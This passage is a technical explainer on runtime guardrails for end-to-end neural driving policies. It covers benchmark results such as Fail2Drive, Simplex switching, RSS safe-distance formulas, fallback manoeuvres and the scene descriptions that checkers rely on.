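# Safety guardrails around end-to-end neural driving policies

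## What an end-to-end driving policy is and what a guardrail adds

An end-to-end driving policy is a neural network, trained as a whole, that turns sensor input into a planned path or driving commands. Tesla, Wayve and Waymo all run cars on networks trained this way. Such a network learns from recorded and simulated driving instead of following rules that engineers wrote. This makes its safety hard to verify, because engineers can measure how it drove on the roads they tried but cannot tell from its weights how it will drive on the next one. Many developers therefore add a guardrail, which is any mechanism outside the policy that can block, change or replace its output while the car drives. Guardrails range from an emergency brake that overrides the network when a pedestrian steps out to a complete second driving system that takes over when the network's output is dangerous.

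### From separate modules to one trained network

For more than two decades, most self-driving cars used a classical stack, a chain of separately engineered modules. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes how this stack works. Cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) collect raw data. A localization module locates the car, often on a high-definition map prepared in advance. Perception finds other road users and estimates their positions and speeds, and prediction forecasts where each will go over the next several seconds. Planning then picks a trajectory, a sequence of positions and speeds for the car to follow, and control converts it into steering, throttle and brake commands.

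Each module passes human-readable output to the next. If the car passes too close to a cyclist, an engineer can check whether perception failed to detect the cyclist or planning left too little room, and can repair one module without changing the others. The chain also produces an explicit scene description, covering objects, free space, lanes and signals, that rules can be applied to.

But nobody can write rules for every situation. In *Autonomous driving stack architecture*, the open-source driving software project Autoware reports that its own classical stack had trouble with unfamiliar scenarios and with manoeuvres that drivers negotiate with each other, such as merges, and that it did not drive like a human. The readable interfaces also have drawbacks. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* that engineers tune perception for detection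 scores that are only weakly related to good planning, and that a list of objects leaves out information that was in the raw images.

An end-to-end policy removes the hand-built interfaces, or at least keeps them from determining what the network learns. Its inputs may include camera images, lidar, radar, the car's own speed, a map, a route command and an instruction in words. Its output may be steering and throttle commands, a single trajectory that a conventional controller follows, or many candidate trajectories with a score for each. The form matters for guardrail design because a trajectory is much easier to check than a steering angle. A trajectory specifies where the car will be in three seconds, and a rule can compare that with where everything else will be.

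Training usually has two phases. In imitation learning the network receives what the sensors recorded while a human drove, and learns to output what the human did next. Formally, training looks for weights $\theta$ that minimise

$$\mathbb{E}_{(o,a)\sim D_{\text{human}}}\big[\ell(\pi_\theta(o),a)\big]$$

where $o$ is an observation, $a$ is the human's action or path, $\pi_\theta(o)$ is the policy's output and $\ell$ measures the distance between the two. Note that the average runs over $D_{\text{human}}$, the situations that human drivers got into. In reinforcement learning the policy drives for itself, often in simulation. It earns a reward for outcomes such as wider safety margins and smoother motion, and training shifts the weights towards whatever earned more. Developers use this phase for events too rare or too dangerous to collect on real roads. Nebot and Berrio Perez expect it to carry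 policies past human safety, though they concede that reward design, simulator fidelity and computing limits affect how much of the gain reaches the road.

End-to-end driving policies vary in how much of their internal processing engineers can inspect. The monolithic version that Autoware describes has no separate traffic light or lane detection, and what the network learns about lights and lanes stays implicit in its internal features. In the component-based version, a learned perception part passes an intermediate representation, such as objects or lanes, to a learned planning part, and both are trained together. Waymo's system is closer to the component-based version. In Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, Waymo's Dragomir Anguelov says that "end-to-end" describes a training strategy, not an architecture. One Waymo module identifies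 the individual objects in a scene, so engineers who know what was there can check whether the module missed anything.

A guardrail can use only the readable outputs that remain available in the car. Guan and colleagues distinguish these from readable outputs that exist only during training, where they help the network learn.

Developers switched to end-to-end policies largely because of weaknesses in the classical stack. Tesla moved to a single network in 2024, and its AI chief, Ashok Elluswamy, said that "codifying human values was really difficult". Wayve argues that one network adapts more easily to new cities. Autoware similarly argues that driving styles in London and Mumbai differ so much that learning them from data looks more practical than coding them. A large fleet also keeps supplying examples to learn from, including moments when a human driver corrected the system.

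### How these policies fail

The same training explains the failures, including those in unfamiliar places. *Don't Test Where You Trained* (2026) compares planners trained with and without drives through the places used for testing. At a wide Boston intersection with no lane markings, two models whose training data included that intersection followed the path the recorded drives had taken. When the training data left the place out, one model turned right, off the drivable area, and the other drifted left. The models' success at the familiar intersection is perhaps more worrying than these failures, because their apparent competence there was partly memory. Unfamiliarity does not explain every failure, though. At another turn, every model cut the corner and hit a queued vehicle, whichever data it had trained on.

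Policies also copy human habits. People roll through stop signs, and Autoware notes that a network that simply imitates them may learn to do the same. This behavior would score well in imitation learning, which measures how closely the network matches human driving.

Errors can also compound. If the policy drifts slightly towards the kerb, its next camera image shows a view that human drivers seldom produced, so its next output is likely to be worse and the car drifts further. A test that compares the policy's path with a recorded human path misses this effect, because the recording does not react. A closed-loop test can capture it, because the policy's outputs move a simulated car and determine what it encounters next. In *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of test on seven models. The model whose paths were closest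 to the human's, 0.73 metres away on average, had the second-worst closed-loop score. The rank correlation between the two measures was −0.36, which with seven models is statistically indistinguishable from zero. They suggest compounding deviations as a possible explanation for such gaps, along with differences in how the tests treat slow driving and other traffic.

### Fail2Drive

A guardrail is most useful in situations the policy was not trained for, so a good test must include some. *Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) provides such a test in CARLA, the simulator most research on closed-loop driving uses. Its 200 routes average 219 metres and form 100 matched pairs. One route in each pair uses a standard CARLA scenario, and the other changes one thing about it while keeping the same location, road and traffic. The changes fall into 17 classes. For example, animals cross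 instead of pedestrians, or a construction site has no warning sign. Because only one thing changes, any difference in score within a pair measures the effect of that change.

The driving score (DS) averages, over $n$ routes, the percentage of each route completed, multiplied by a penalty factor for every infraction:

$$\mathrm{DS}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathrm{RC}_i\prod_{j}p_{ij}$$

Here $\mathrm{RC}_i$ is the completion of route $i$ and $p_{ij}$ is the factor for its $j$-th infraction, which is 0.50 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.60 for hitting a vehicle and 0.70 for running a red light. A car that finishes its route but hits one vehicle scores 60. That drive adds nothing to the success rate (SR), which is the percentage of routes finished without any infraction. The harmonic mean (HM) combines the two as $2\cdot\mathrm{DS}\cdot\mathrm{SR}/(\mathrm{DS}+\mathrm{SR})$ and is closer to the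 lower of the two. Fail2Drive takes its scoring from an older benchmark, Bench2Drive, which leaves out the penalty for driving too slowly, as *SimLingo* (2025) explains. An overly cautious guardrail therefore lowers the score if it stops the car short of its destination, but hardly affects it if it only slows the car down.

Gerstenecker and colleagues tested seven learned models, with these harmonic means:

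| Model | Familiar routes | Altered routes | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| TCP | 30.3 | 27.5 | −9.1% |
| UniAD | 41.2 | 33.9 | −17.6% |
| Orion | 52.5 | 48.5 | −7.7% |
| HiP-AD | 72.4 | 61.5 | −15.1% |
| TransFuser++ | 80.8 | 67.5 | −16.5% |
| SimLingo | 80.9 | 62.2 | −23.1% |
| PlanT 2.0 | 86.4 | 64.8 | −25.0% |

The average loss is 16.3%, and for success rate alone it is 22.8%. Unlike the other models, PlanT 2.0 receives the true positions of objects from the simulator and needs no sensors. Without it, the average loss is about 14.9%. PlanT 2.0 lost more than any other model, so better perception alone would not close the gap. A rule-based driver with the same privileged information lost only 1.7%, but it had been extended to handle these scenarios, so its score shows little more than that the routes are solvable.

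The average also hides large differences between types of scenario. For the four strongest models, the harmonic mean fell by 53.6% in scenarios that call for an unusual decision, such as waiting at a completely blocked road, but by 7.2% in those that only change the look of something the car must brake for. When a wall bearing a photograph of a road blocked the way, all four models' scores fell from around 100 to zero, including that of TransFuser++, which has lidar. A simple rule to brake when something solid fills the lane ahead would presumably have stopped the car.

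TransFuser++ also failed at a blocked road, where it correctly detected a vehicle in front but still planned to drive at full speed. Elsewhere, it drew no box around an obstacle that was clearly visible in the lidar data. A checker that compared the plan with the policy's own list of objects would catch the first error but miss the second.

Newer policies score higher but still do worse on the altered routes. *AutoAgent0* (2026) reports that BridgeDrive, one of the best, scores 93.3 on the familiar routes and 78.3 on the altered ones, a loss of about 16%. All these figures come from simulation, so they are limited evidence of how the policies would perform on real roads. They are most useful for comparing systems with and without a guardrail, provided that nobody tuned the guardrail on the altered routes.

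### Proposer and checker

In most guardrails, the policy proposes an action and a separate component, the checker, checks whether it is acceptable. The car carries out the action if it passes and otherwise uses a fallback, which may be braking, a different path or another driving system. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) calls this structure Doer/Checker/Fallback. Simplex is an older name for a related idea. In *Synergistic Simplex*, Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026) describe it as pairing learned components with safety monitors that engineers can verify.

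Guardrails are attractive because checking a plan should be easier than making one. Choosing how to merge into heavy traffic takes judgement that is hard to write down, but a checker can use geometry and a forecast of the motion of a van in the next lane to decide whether a given merge would hit it. The checker must first detect the van, however, and Bansal and colleagues regard the limited performance of safety monitors as a major bottleneck. A checker can let a dangerous proposal through (a missed hazard) or block a safe one (a needless intervention).

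There are four places where a guardrail can act, and one car may use several of them.

- Candidate trajectories: where the policy produces many plans, the checker strikes out those that break a rule and the car follows the best-ranked survivor. The system in *AutoAgent0* does this, and so does an optional Autoware component that rejects candidates for crossing map boundaries or breaking traffic-light rules.
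- The chosen trajectory: the checker examines the single plan the policy has settled on. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) describes monitors that compare this plan with the predicted motion of nearby road users and hand control to a fallback controller if the two conflict.
- The final command: a filter inspects the steering, throttle and brake values just before they reach the car. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ROSE-Drive*, place a safety filter at this point. It covers mistakes made anywhere upstream, including in the controller that follows the trajectory, but a command on its own reveals little about where the car is heading.
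- A switch to another stack: a second planner, possibly a whole classical stack, takes over the driving.

Rejecting bad plans can reduce collisions without helping a car complete more routes. In *AutoAgent0*, adding a rule check with a cautious fallback to one policy on Fail2Drive cut collisions from 0.445 to 0.095 per route, but the success rate fell from 63.4% to 60.0% because the car cannot finish a route if it has no good plan to replace the one it rejected. Adding better scene information and a planner for getting past obstructions raised the success rate to 83.4%, though collisions rose to 0.145 per route. Huang and colleagues found a similar pattern on 62 Bench2Drive routes, weighted towards ones that were hard for their policy. The policy alone succeeded on 39 routes, and adding extra perception and the safety filter raised that to 41. Their full system, which also generates its own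 manoeuvres, succeeded on 60. Much of the apparent benefit of a guardrail may therefore come from a second source of driving skill.

### Who is watching: Level 2 and Level 4

How much a guardrail must do depends on whether a human is supervising. The standard SAE J3016 defines six levels of driving automation, from 0 to 5, and two of them matter most for end-to-end policies. At Level 2 the system assists and the human remains responsible. Nebot and Berrio Perez describe supervised products that can steer, brake and choose lanes for an entire city trip while the driver watches the road, ready to take over instantly. At Level 4 the car drives without a human fallback, inside stated limits such as a particular city. (Level 3 lies between them: the car drives, but a human must take over on request.)

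The driver of a Level 2 car acts as both a checker and a fallback. The driver may notice that the policy is heading for a parked truck and steer away, or can drive on if the car stops for no reason. A Level 4 car has to perform both functions itself, and a fallback that leaves it stopped in a junction creates a new problem.

This makes safety records hard to compare, because a supervised car's record reflects the policy, its guardrail and the driver together. A crash that the driver prevents doesn't appear in the statistics, and it is often unclear whether the guardrail would have prevented it anyway. A low crash rate at Level 2 is therefore weak evidence of how safely the same software would drive alone. Fail2Drive's tests have no supervisor in the car, so in that one respect they are closer to Level 4.

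## Specifying what the guardrail must prevent and what the car does instead

A checker must judge proposals many times a second, so it needs a condition a computer can evaluate. Engineers build one by choosing a hazard, such as running into the car ahead, and working out which measurable quantities determine whether the car can still avoid it. They must also choose what the car does when the condition fails. In several of the tests below, the choice of fallback action limited the guardrail more than the choice of condition.

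### Turning a hazard into a condition

The best-known conditions of this kind come from Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of the driver-assistance company Mobileye set out in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). RSS formalises five common-sense driving rules. A car should not hit the vehicle ahead, cut in recklessly or assume that others will give way. It should drive carefully where visibility is poor and avoid an accident whenever it can do so without causing another.

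For the first rule, the danger is that the lead car brakes hard and the car behind cannot stop in time. In the worst case the rear car speeds up while it is still responding and then brakes only moderately. The smallest safe gap is the distance the rear car covers before it stops, minus the distance the lead car covers:

$$d_{\min}=\left[v_r\,\rho+\tfrac{1}{2}a_{\text{max,accel}}\,\rho^2+\frac{(v_r+\rho\,a_{\text{max,accel}})^2}{2a_{\text{min,brake}}}-\frac{v_f^2}{2a_{\text{max,brake}}}\right]_+$$

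Here $v_r$ and $v_f$ are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and $\rho$ is the rear car's response time. During that time the rear car accelerates by at most $a_{\text{max,accel}}$, and afterwards it brakes by at least $a_{\text{min,brake}}$. The front car brakes by at most $a_{\text{max,brake}}$. The brackets with a plus sign turn a negative result into zero.

Suppose both cars travel at 15 m/s (54 km/h). The rear car responds in 0.5 s, may accelerate at 2 m/s² during that time, and then brakes at 4 m/s², while the lead car brakes at 8 m/s². During the response, the rear car covers 7.5 + 0.25 = 7.75 m and reaches 16 m/s. It then needs 16²/8 = 32 m to stop. The lead car stops in 15²/16 ≈ 14.1 m, so the required gap is 39.75 − 14.06 ≈ 25.7 m. If the rear car held its speed during the response, the required gap would be 21.6 m. The extra 4.1 m suits a neural policy, which may be accelerating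 until the checker overrides it.

The 25.7 m distance is enough only if the lead driver brakes no harder than 8 m/s² and does not reverse. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set values like the 8 m/s² limit, because a car that allowed for unlimited braking would have to treat every moving vehicle as if it were stationary.

When the gap falls below $d_{\min}$, RSS defines the situation as dangerous and prescribes a "proper response". The car has the response time $\rho$ to react, and then it must brake at $a_{\text{min,brake}}$ or harder until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. If it stops while the gap is still too small, it must stay stopped. The safety proof is by induction. A collision can happen only after the situation has become dangerous, and a car that follows the proper response gets through each dangerous period without colliding. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023)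 formally proves the same-direction rule from the cars' equations of motion.

Pairing the condition with a response also keeps the computation small, because the car calculates an acceleration limit for each nearby vehicle separately and applies the strictest one. This works because the rule never requires a car to speed up when another approaches fast from behind. If it did, a car between a tailgater and a braking lead car would have to speed up and brake at the same time.

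Pedestrians and crossing traffic need a more general condition. *Fail-safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization* computes the region that each road user could legally occupy at every future moment. A trajectory is collision-free if the car's footprint never overlaps any of these regions. This is much stricter than planning around each road user's most likely motion, and the regions grow quickly over time. Rejecting every plan that overlaps them would rule out a lot of ordinary driving, so the method checks only part of the policy's plan and adds an escape route.

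The condition must also change with circumstances, because a rule with fixed numbers can fail to account for changes in what is acceptable or in what the car can do. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) draw this distinction in their review *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles*. When something blocks the view of a crosswalk, a speed that was acceptable may no longer be, although the car handles as before. Ice may leave the forbidden area unchanged but lengthen the distance the car needs to stay out of it.

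### Simplex: switching while recovery is still possible

The following-distance rule works because braking succeeds from every state the rule allows. The Simplex architecture applies the same idea to any controller engineers cannot verify. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025) traces it to a need to try out new, complex controllers on safety-critical machines. The architecture has three parts: the unverified controller (here the policy), a simpler trusted controller, and a switch that decides which of them drives.

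1. The policy proposes an action.
2. The switch predicts the state the car would be in after carrying out that action for a short time.
3. It tests whether the trusted controller could still recover from that predicted state.
4. If so, the action goes ahead. If not, the trusted controller takes over at once, from the current state, which passed the same test one cycle earlier.
5. The trusted controller drives until the car is well clear of trouble, and the policy then gets control back.

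The third step depends on a set of recoverable states, often called the region of attraction. Write $x(t)$ for the car's state under the trusted controller, $\mathcal{X}_S$ for the states that count as safe, and $\mathcal{E}$ for a small target region around normal driving. The recoverable set is then

$$\mathcal{A}=\{x(0)\;:\;x(t)\in\mathcal{X}_S\ \text{for all}\ t\ge 0,\ \text{and}\ x(t)\to\mathcal{E}\}$$

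A state can be safe now without being recoverable. Under the assumptions of the worked example, a car travelling at 15 m/s, 20 m behind another, has not collided but is no longer guaranteed to stop in time if the lead car brakes hard. A switch that activates only when a collision is imminent therefore acts too late. One that uses a very cautious estimate of $\mathcal{A}$ takes control away from the policy unnecessarily.

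Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) try to reduce that caution in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*. They use a small delivery robot that has to stay within 1 m of its path. Before deployment, they compute separate recoverable sets for different ranges of path curvature, and while the robot is driving, the switch uses only the sets that match the path ahead. They also certify two trusted controllers. The slower one can recover from more states, so the robot can begin a recovery with it and then switch to the faster one to get back to the path sooner.

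Their rule for handing control back uses a quantity $V(x)=x^{\top}Px$, which measures how far the robot is from its ideal state and shrinks as the trusted controller corrects the error. The matrix $P$ sets how much each kind of error counts. The policy regains control when

$$V(x)\le \alpha c,\qquad 0<\alpha<1$$

where $c$ marks the edge of the target region $\mathcal{E}$. Taking over near the edge of the recoverable set but handing back only deep inside it stops the two controllers from alternating rapidly, which Nesti and colleagues warn could itself make the vehicle unstable. The exact value of $\alpha$ made no systematic difference in Jäger and colleagues' simulations. The rule looks only at the vehicle's state, however. A policy that still plans a path through the same obstacle will get control back and promptly lose it again.

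#### What delay does

Any delay between the policy's mistake and the first effective correction leaves the car less room to recover. In the worked RSS example, each extra tenth of a second of response time adds about 2.4 m to the required gap, and a response time of one second raises it from 25.7 m to about 38 m.

Jäger and colleagues measured the effect of such lags by injecting faults that drove the robot off its path. In an idealised simulation, it was enough for the switch to look one control period ahead (0.05 s). The largest deviation in 4,000 runs was 0.98 m, just inside the limit. On the physical robot, the same setting failed badly. The table adds up their results over three path curvatures and three choices of trusted controller:

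| Look-ahead | Largest deviation | Interventions | Breaches of the 1 m limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 s | 11.44 m | 48 | 27 |
| 0.25 s | 2.31 m | 58 | 36 |
| 0.50 s | 1.11 m | 129 | 3 |
| 0.75 s | 0.68 m | 70 | 0 |

The cause was the mathematical model behind the recoverable sets, which left out effects such as wheel slip and motor lag. The switch's computing time, 0.03 ms on average and 4.1 ms at worst, was too short to be the cause. A longer look-ahead made up for the missing effects by triggering the switch earlier. The proof held only for the model, so the team had to find the right margin for the robot by experiment. With a look-ahead of 0.6 s, the system supervised a neural network trained by imitation on an outdoor track. Over three runs, the network needed about one short intervention per run, and the robot stayed within 0.41 m of its path.

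This is encouraging for a robot that moves at about walking pace and whose recoverable set involves only two quantities, sideways error and heading error. Even for this robot, verifying one controller setting took about 100 minutes on a laptop. A car in traffic must track many more quantities, including the motion of everyone nearby, and Jäger and colleagues leave such larger problems to future work.

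Neural networks also add delay, because the software and graphics processors that run them deliver results at irregular intervals. Nesti and colleagues therefore run the switch and the trusted controller in an isolated partition of the same chip, under an operating system with predictable timing. If the network's output arrives late, the trusted controller can take over as it would for a dangerous output. This isolation does not establish that the network fails independently of the switch and trusted controller. *Certifiable State Integrity Should Be Built from Local Validity, Not Global Scale* (2026) argues that a safety case for a Simplex system must also examine shared sensors, power and processors, and must show that the switch detects hazards early enough for the fallback to work.

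### Commands that are safe but ruin the trip

A car can also fail without coming near a collision, for instance by driving into a closed area or choosing a route it cannot finish. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (Tsai and Hariri, 2026) extends the checker's condition to such cases. Its monitor simulates each high-level command several steps ahead and rejects it if the car would come too close to a collision or the road edge, miss a required checkpoint, enter a restricted zone or exceed its remaining fuel budget. A cautious fallback then replaces the rejected command, following the lane and slowing the car down.

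They tested this in highway-env, a simple driving simulator, by corrupting the planner's commands in 108 runs per method. Without a guardrail, 44% of missions succeeded. A Simplex guardrail that checked only driving safety also scored 44%, unsurprisingly, since it had no information about checkpoints or closed zones. The mission-level monitor raised success to 73% and cut entries into restricted zones from 0.31 to 0.15 per run. In a smaller trial of 36 runs per method, with a pretrained neural network issuing the commands, success rose from 28% to 75%.

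The number of steps the monitor looked ahead also mattered here. With one step, it triggered the fallback nearly 17 times per run, and only 52% of missions succeeded. With four steps, it triggered the fallback about five times per run, and 72% succeeded. On runs without faults, Tsai and Hariri found that the monitor rejected between 1% and 11% of good commands, depending on the look-ahead. These rates are a rough guide at best, because they show no steady trend and the accompanying success figures suggest only about six runs per setting.

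In 9 of the 30 runs that still failed, the monitor detected the problem late or not at all. In all 30, the fallback had taken over but could not save the mission, most often in dense traffic. Better detection alone would not have prevented most of these failures.

### Choosing the fallback

Most fallbacks are designed to bring the car to a minimal risk condition, a stable stopped state, when it cannot continue safely. Designers can choose how the car gets there and whether it needs to stop at all.

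#### Braking in the lane

Braking in the lane is the simplest option. It needs the least information about the surroundings and can begin immediately. It is also the proper response that RSS prescribes for a short following gap, although *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the model's logic, notes that such responses can be harsh.

Harsh braking can also shift the risk to the car behind. Suppose a guardrail brakes at 8 m/s² from 15 m/s, and the following driver, travelling at the same speed, takes one second to react and then brakes at 6 m/s². That driver needs a gap of about 20 m, so one following at 15 m will hit the car. If the guardrail brakes at 4 m/s² instead, a gap of about 6 m is enough. The following driver would probably be legally at fault, but if the checker braked for a hazard that did not exist, the guardrail has caused a crash that the policy would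 have avoided.

Where the car stops matters as well as how it brakes. A car that stops on a level crossing, in the middle of a junction or just past a blind bend has not reached a minimal risk condition in any useful sense. Nor has one that stops in the fast lane of a motorway, where it may be stationary for minutes while others approach at full speed. A sensible specification therefore lists the places where the car must not stop and lets the fallback drive it slowly through them if the way is clear.

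Preparing earlier can make hard stops rarer. Zheng and colleagues compare two planners facing a car that may cut in on a highway. A reactive planner drives normally until it detects the cut-in, then makes a conservative stop. A proactive planner follows a path from which it can still respond to either outcome, and commits only once the other driver's intention is clear. Their review finds that developers mostly handle internal faults, such as a dead sensor, reactively, while uncertain behavior by other drivers increasingly calls for the proactive method. A guardrail can use both methods.

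#### Keeping a verified plan in reserve

Pek and Althoff's system ensures that the car always has an escape plan it has already checked. In each planning cycle, the system takes the main planner's intended trajectory and finds the last point on it from which a safe escape still exists. It then attaches a fail-safe trajectory that starts at that point and ends in a safe state, such as a standstill in a suitable area. If the combined plan is collision-free for every legal movement of other road users, the car may follow it. If the system cannot verify a new plan, the car continues with the old one, including its escape.

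The safety argument is again inductive. The car begins at a standstill, which is safe, and from then on it either gets a newly verified plan or still has the previous one. The main planner can be a neural network, because the argument doesn't depend on how well it plans. The car can return to normal driving as soon as the system verifies a new plan.

The fail-safe planner tries braking first, since passengers tend to prefer it, and considers swerving into another lane only when braking cannot avoid the collision. If neither works, the car executes the fail-safe trajectory from the previous cycle.

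Pek and Althoff conducted 127 driving experiments with a BMW 7-series. In one, they replaced the main planner with a deliberately bad one that chose random speeds and weaved from side to side. The car accelerated to about 10 m/s towards a foam dummy vehicle, and the fail-safe plan stopped the car directly in front of the dummy. In another, a simulated vehicle cut in and braked hard, and the test car swerved onto the shoulder.

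The researchers then checked how often the system would have intervened, using recordings of a human driving a 17 km route in real traffic near Munich. On the drive with the most interventions, the system could not verify 101 of 6,157 situations (1.64%). The researchers judged that intervening would have been justified in 47 of these, including 26 where the human was following too closely, and needless in the other 54. Most of the needless interventions occurred because the system had no right-of-way rules and so predicted maneuvers that other drivers were not entitled to make, but 14 occurred because the numerical solver failed. The longest needless intervention would have lasted 1.75 s and slowed the car by about 30%. These figures come from human driving, and an end-to-end policy might trigger the guardrail more or less often.

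A designer should write down the limits of the guarantee. It assumes that the sensors detect every obstacle as soon as it comes into view, and it covers only collisions that the car causes. When the car stays in its lane, the fail-safe planner ignores vehicles behind it because the law requires them to keep their distance. A verified stop can therefore still end in a rear-end collision.

Related work adapts the idea to roads that the car cannot fully see. In *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* (2026), the car may act on an optimistic plan only if it will still have a safe fallback at the next step, whatever other road users do within traffic rules. In *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* (2018), if a plan fails verification, the planner shifts its acceleration gradually towards the fail-safe one until the plan passes, rather than switching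 at once. The paper also identifies a trade-off between how comfortable the escape manoeuvre is and how likely the car is to need it. A gentle stop takes more room, so the car runs out of room for it sooner.

#### Pulling over

On a fast road, stopping on the shoulder is usually much better than stopping in the lane, but it is also harder. The trusted controller has to find a shoulder, check that it is empty and wide enough, and perhaps cross a lane of traffic first. The sensors have to keep working for several seconds while it does this, and they may not if a sensor fault triggered the fallback.

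Pek and Althoff's cut-in test shows that a verified fallback can swerve onto a shoulder when the car is already beside it. The swerve could also begin one planning step (0.25 s) later than braking could, which gave the main planner slightly longer to resolve the situation. A full pull-over across traffic takes longer and needs a correspondingly longer verified plan. One reasonable arrangement is to start slowing in the lane at once and move to the shoulder only if the checker can verify the way there. *Better Safe Than Sorry* (2024) describes a structure that could support this, in which every driving behavior supplies both a planned and a fail-safe trajectory, and fallback layers can use the fail-safe one.

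#### Planning a way round

Stopping does not help when the policy's plan is bad and the obstacle will not move. A car that stops behind a double-parked lorry, for example, can be stuck there indefinitely. The useful fallback in such cases is another route past the obstruction, which the recovery planner in *AutoAgent0* is meant to find.

Such a planner is much more complex than an emergency brake, which weakens the case for treating it as the trusted part of a Simplex system. It may have to cross into the oncoming lane, where a mistake is more dangerous than it is behind a stationary lorry. Its plans should therefore pass the same checker as the policy's, with a verified stop as a fallback. The checker also needs information on where the obstruction ends, whether the oncoming lane is clear and for how long, which the gap to the vehicle ahead doesn't provide.

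## Giving the checker a description of the scene

The checker's rules need information about the road, but an end-to-end policy may output only a trajectory. A guardrail can still work even if the policy doesn't make its decisions through an intermediate representation, such as a list of objects and lanes.

A checker can apply a rule about pedestrians only if some component detects pedestrians, but the policy does not have to base its own decisions on those detections. The checker computes a verdict $V(\tau,s)$ from a proposed trajectory $\tau$ and a scene description $s$. The policy's internal features are not inputs to $V$, so an accurate description and a sound rule give the right verdict however the policy arrived at $\tau$. Engineers can also measure how often a detector misses pedestrians on labelled recordings without examining the policy's internals.

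Basing both the plan and the check on one description can weaken the guardrail. Suppose a detector misses 1% of pedestrians and the policy plans only from that detector's list. In 10,000 encounters, the list omits the pedestrian about 100 times, and each time the policy may plan to drive through the spot where the pedestrian is standing. A checker that reads the same list approves all of these plans. This is a common-cause failure, in which one flaw makes the policy and its checker fail together. A checker with its own detector, which also misses 1% of pedestrians but independently of the first, approves only about one of these plans. Real detectors probably tend to miss the same people, such as someone half hidden behind a van, so the actual benefit of a second detector is smaller.

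### Where the description can come from

The easiest source for a scene description is the policy's existing output. Many end-to-end policies produce plenty that a checker can use because, as Guan and colleagues point out, they still have structure but learn it. UniAD, for example, trains detection, tracking, mapping and motion prediction together to support the final plan. Other policies give a checker much less. World4Drive plans from an internal state learned without labelled objects, so it may have no list of pedestrians for the checker to read.

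The policy's own outputs are most useful to a checker when the plan contradicts them. For example, TransFuser++ detected a vehicle but planned to drive towards it at full speed. A checker could catch that error by comparing the plan with the detection, but the same outputs would not help it catch an obstacle that the policy missed.

A separate perception network could detect such an obstacle, but it needs extra computing power. It also shares some weaknesses with the policy if both use the same cameras or learned from similar recordings. If glare blinds a shared camera, both networks lose its view of the scene, which is the argument for giving the checker physically separate sensors.

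A checker can also work without a scene description by limiting only the car's motion. For example, it can reject a plan to turn at 15 m/s on a radius of 20 m without any information about the road, because the turn needs a sideways acceleration of 15²/20 ≈ 11 m/s², more than ordinary tyres can provide. But it will also approve a plan that hits a pedestrian if the car's motion stays within the limits.

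| Source | What the checker can catch | Errors it shares with the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Motion limits only | Impossible or violent manoeuvres, excessive speed | No perception errors, but it cannot detect any hazard outside the car |
| The policy's own outputs | Plans that contradict what the policy detected | Every missed, invented or misplaced object |
| A separate perception network | Also objects that the policy missed | Sensor failures and gaps in training data that both have in common |

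A stored map can supplement any of these by supplying lanes and road edges without live perception. However, it omits roadworks that started after it was last updated, and an error in the car's estimated position shifts every lane at once.

### AutoAgent0: a separate detector around a frozen policy

*AutoAgent0* tests a checker with its own scene description around policies that its developers left unchanged. Most of the experiments use SparseDriveV2, a policy that drives from six cameras and outputs many scored trajectories. The system works as follows:

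1. The policy proposes its best 30 trajectories, each four seconds long.
2. A separate detector, adapted from the driving policy BridgeDrive, lists nearby objects. Lidar and radar data correct the positions of its boxes. Where camera and lidar disagree about an object, a vision-language model (a network that takes images and text and answers in text) can review the case and keep or drop the object.
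3. A rule-based verifier scores the trajectories against this list and a detailed map. The car follows the best one that passes.
4. If none passes, the vision-language model picks a manoeuvre from a library of 15, such as waiting, reversing or borrowing the next lane. Ordinary code turns the choice into trajectories, which must pass the same verifier. If the search finds nothing acceptable, the car brakes.

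The verifier's score is

$$N\cdot D\cdot P\cdot\frac{5T+5E+2L}{12}$$

Any of the first three terms can rule out a plan. $N$ is zero if the plan leads to a predicted collision within a set time, $D$ is zero if it ends off the road, and $P$ is zero if it leaves too little time before hitting a pedestrian. The other terms trade off against each other. $T$ is 1 if the plan leaves enough time before a collision with anything and 0 otherwise, $E$ measures progress from 0 to 1, and $L$ is 1 if the plan ends near the centre of a lane.

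A plan passes if it scores 0.43 or above. If any two of $T$, $E$ and $L$ are zero, the score is at most 5/12 ≈ 0.417 and the plan fails, but a plan with only one at zero can pass. A plan to stand still can therefore pass, which is sensible, but so can one that comes too close to another vehicle while making good progress. The main configuration also compares only the end of each plan with the map, so it could approve a trajectory that clips a kerb halfway through. "Verified" here means much less than it does in Pek and Althoff's system, which checks every legal movement of other road users.

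#### What each part contributes

The developers added the parts one at a time and drove all 200 Fail2Drive routes, three times each. These are averages over the familiar and altered routes:

| Configuration | Driving score | Success rate | Collisions per route |
|---|---|---|---|
| SparseDriveV2 alone | 66.5 | 63.4% | 0.445 |
| With rule checks | 69.1 | 60.0% | 0.095 |
| With rule checks and a refined scene | 76.0 | 74.0% | 0.050 |
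| With recovery planning as well | 80.0 | 83.4% | 0.145 |
| Full system with a perfect scene | 81.4 | 90.3% | 0.110 |

Comparing the second and third rows is most informative for choosing a scene description. Both use the same rules and braking fallback, but the better description in the third row raises the success rate by 14 percentage points and roughly halves the remaining collisions. Detecting objects that were previously missed prevents crashes, while removing false detections reduces needless interventions.

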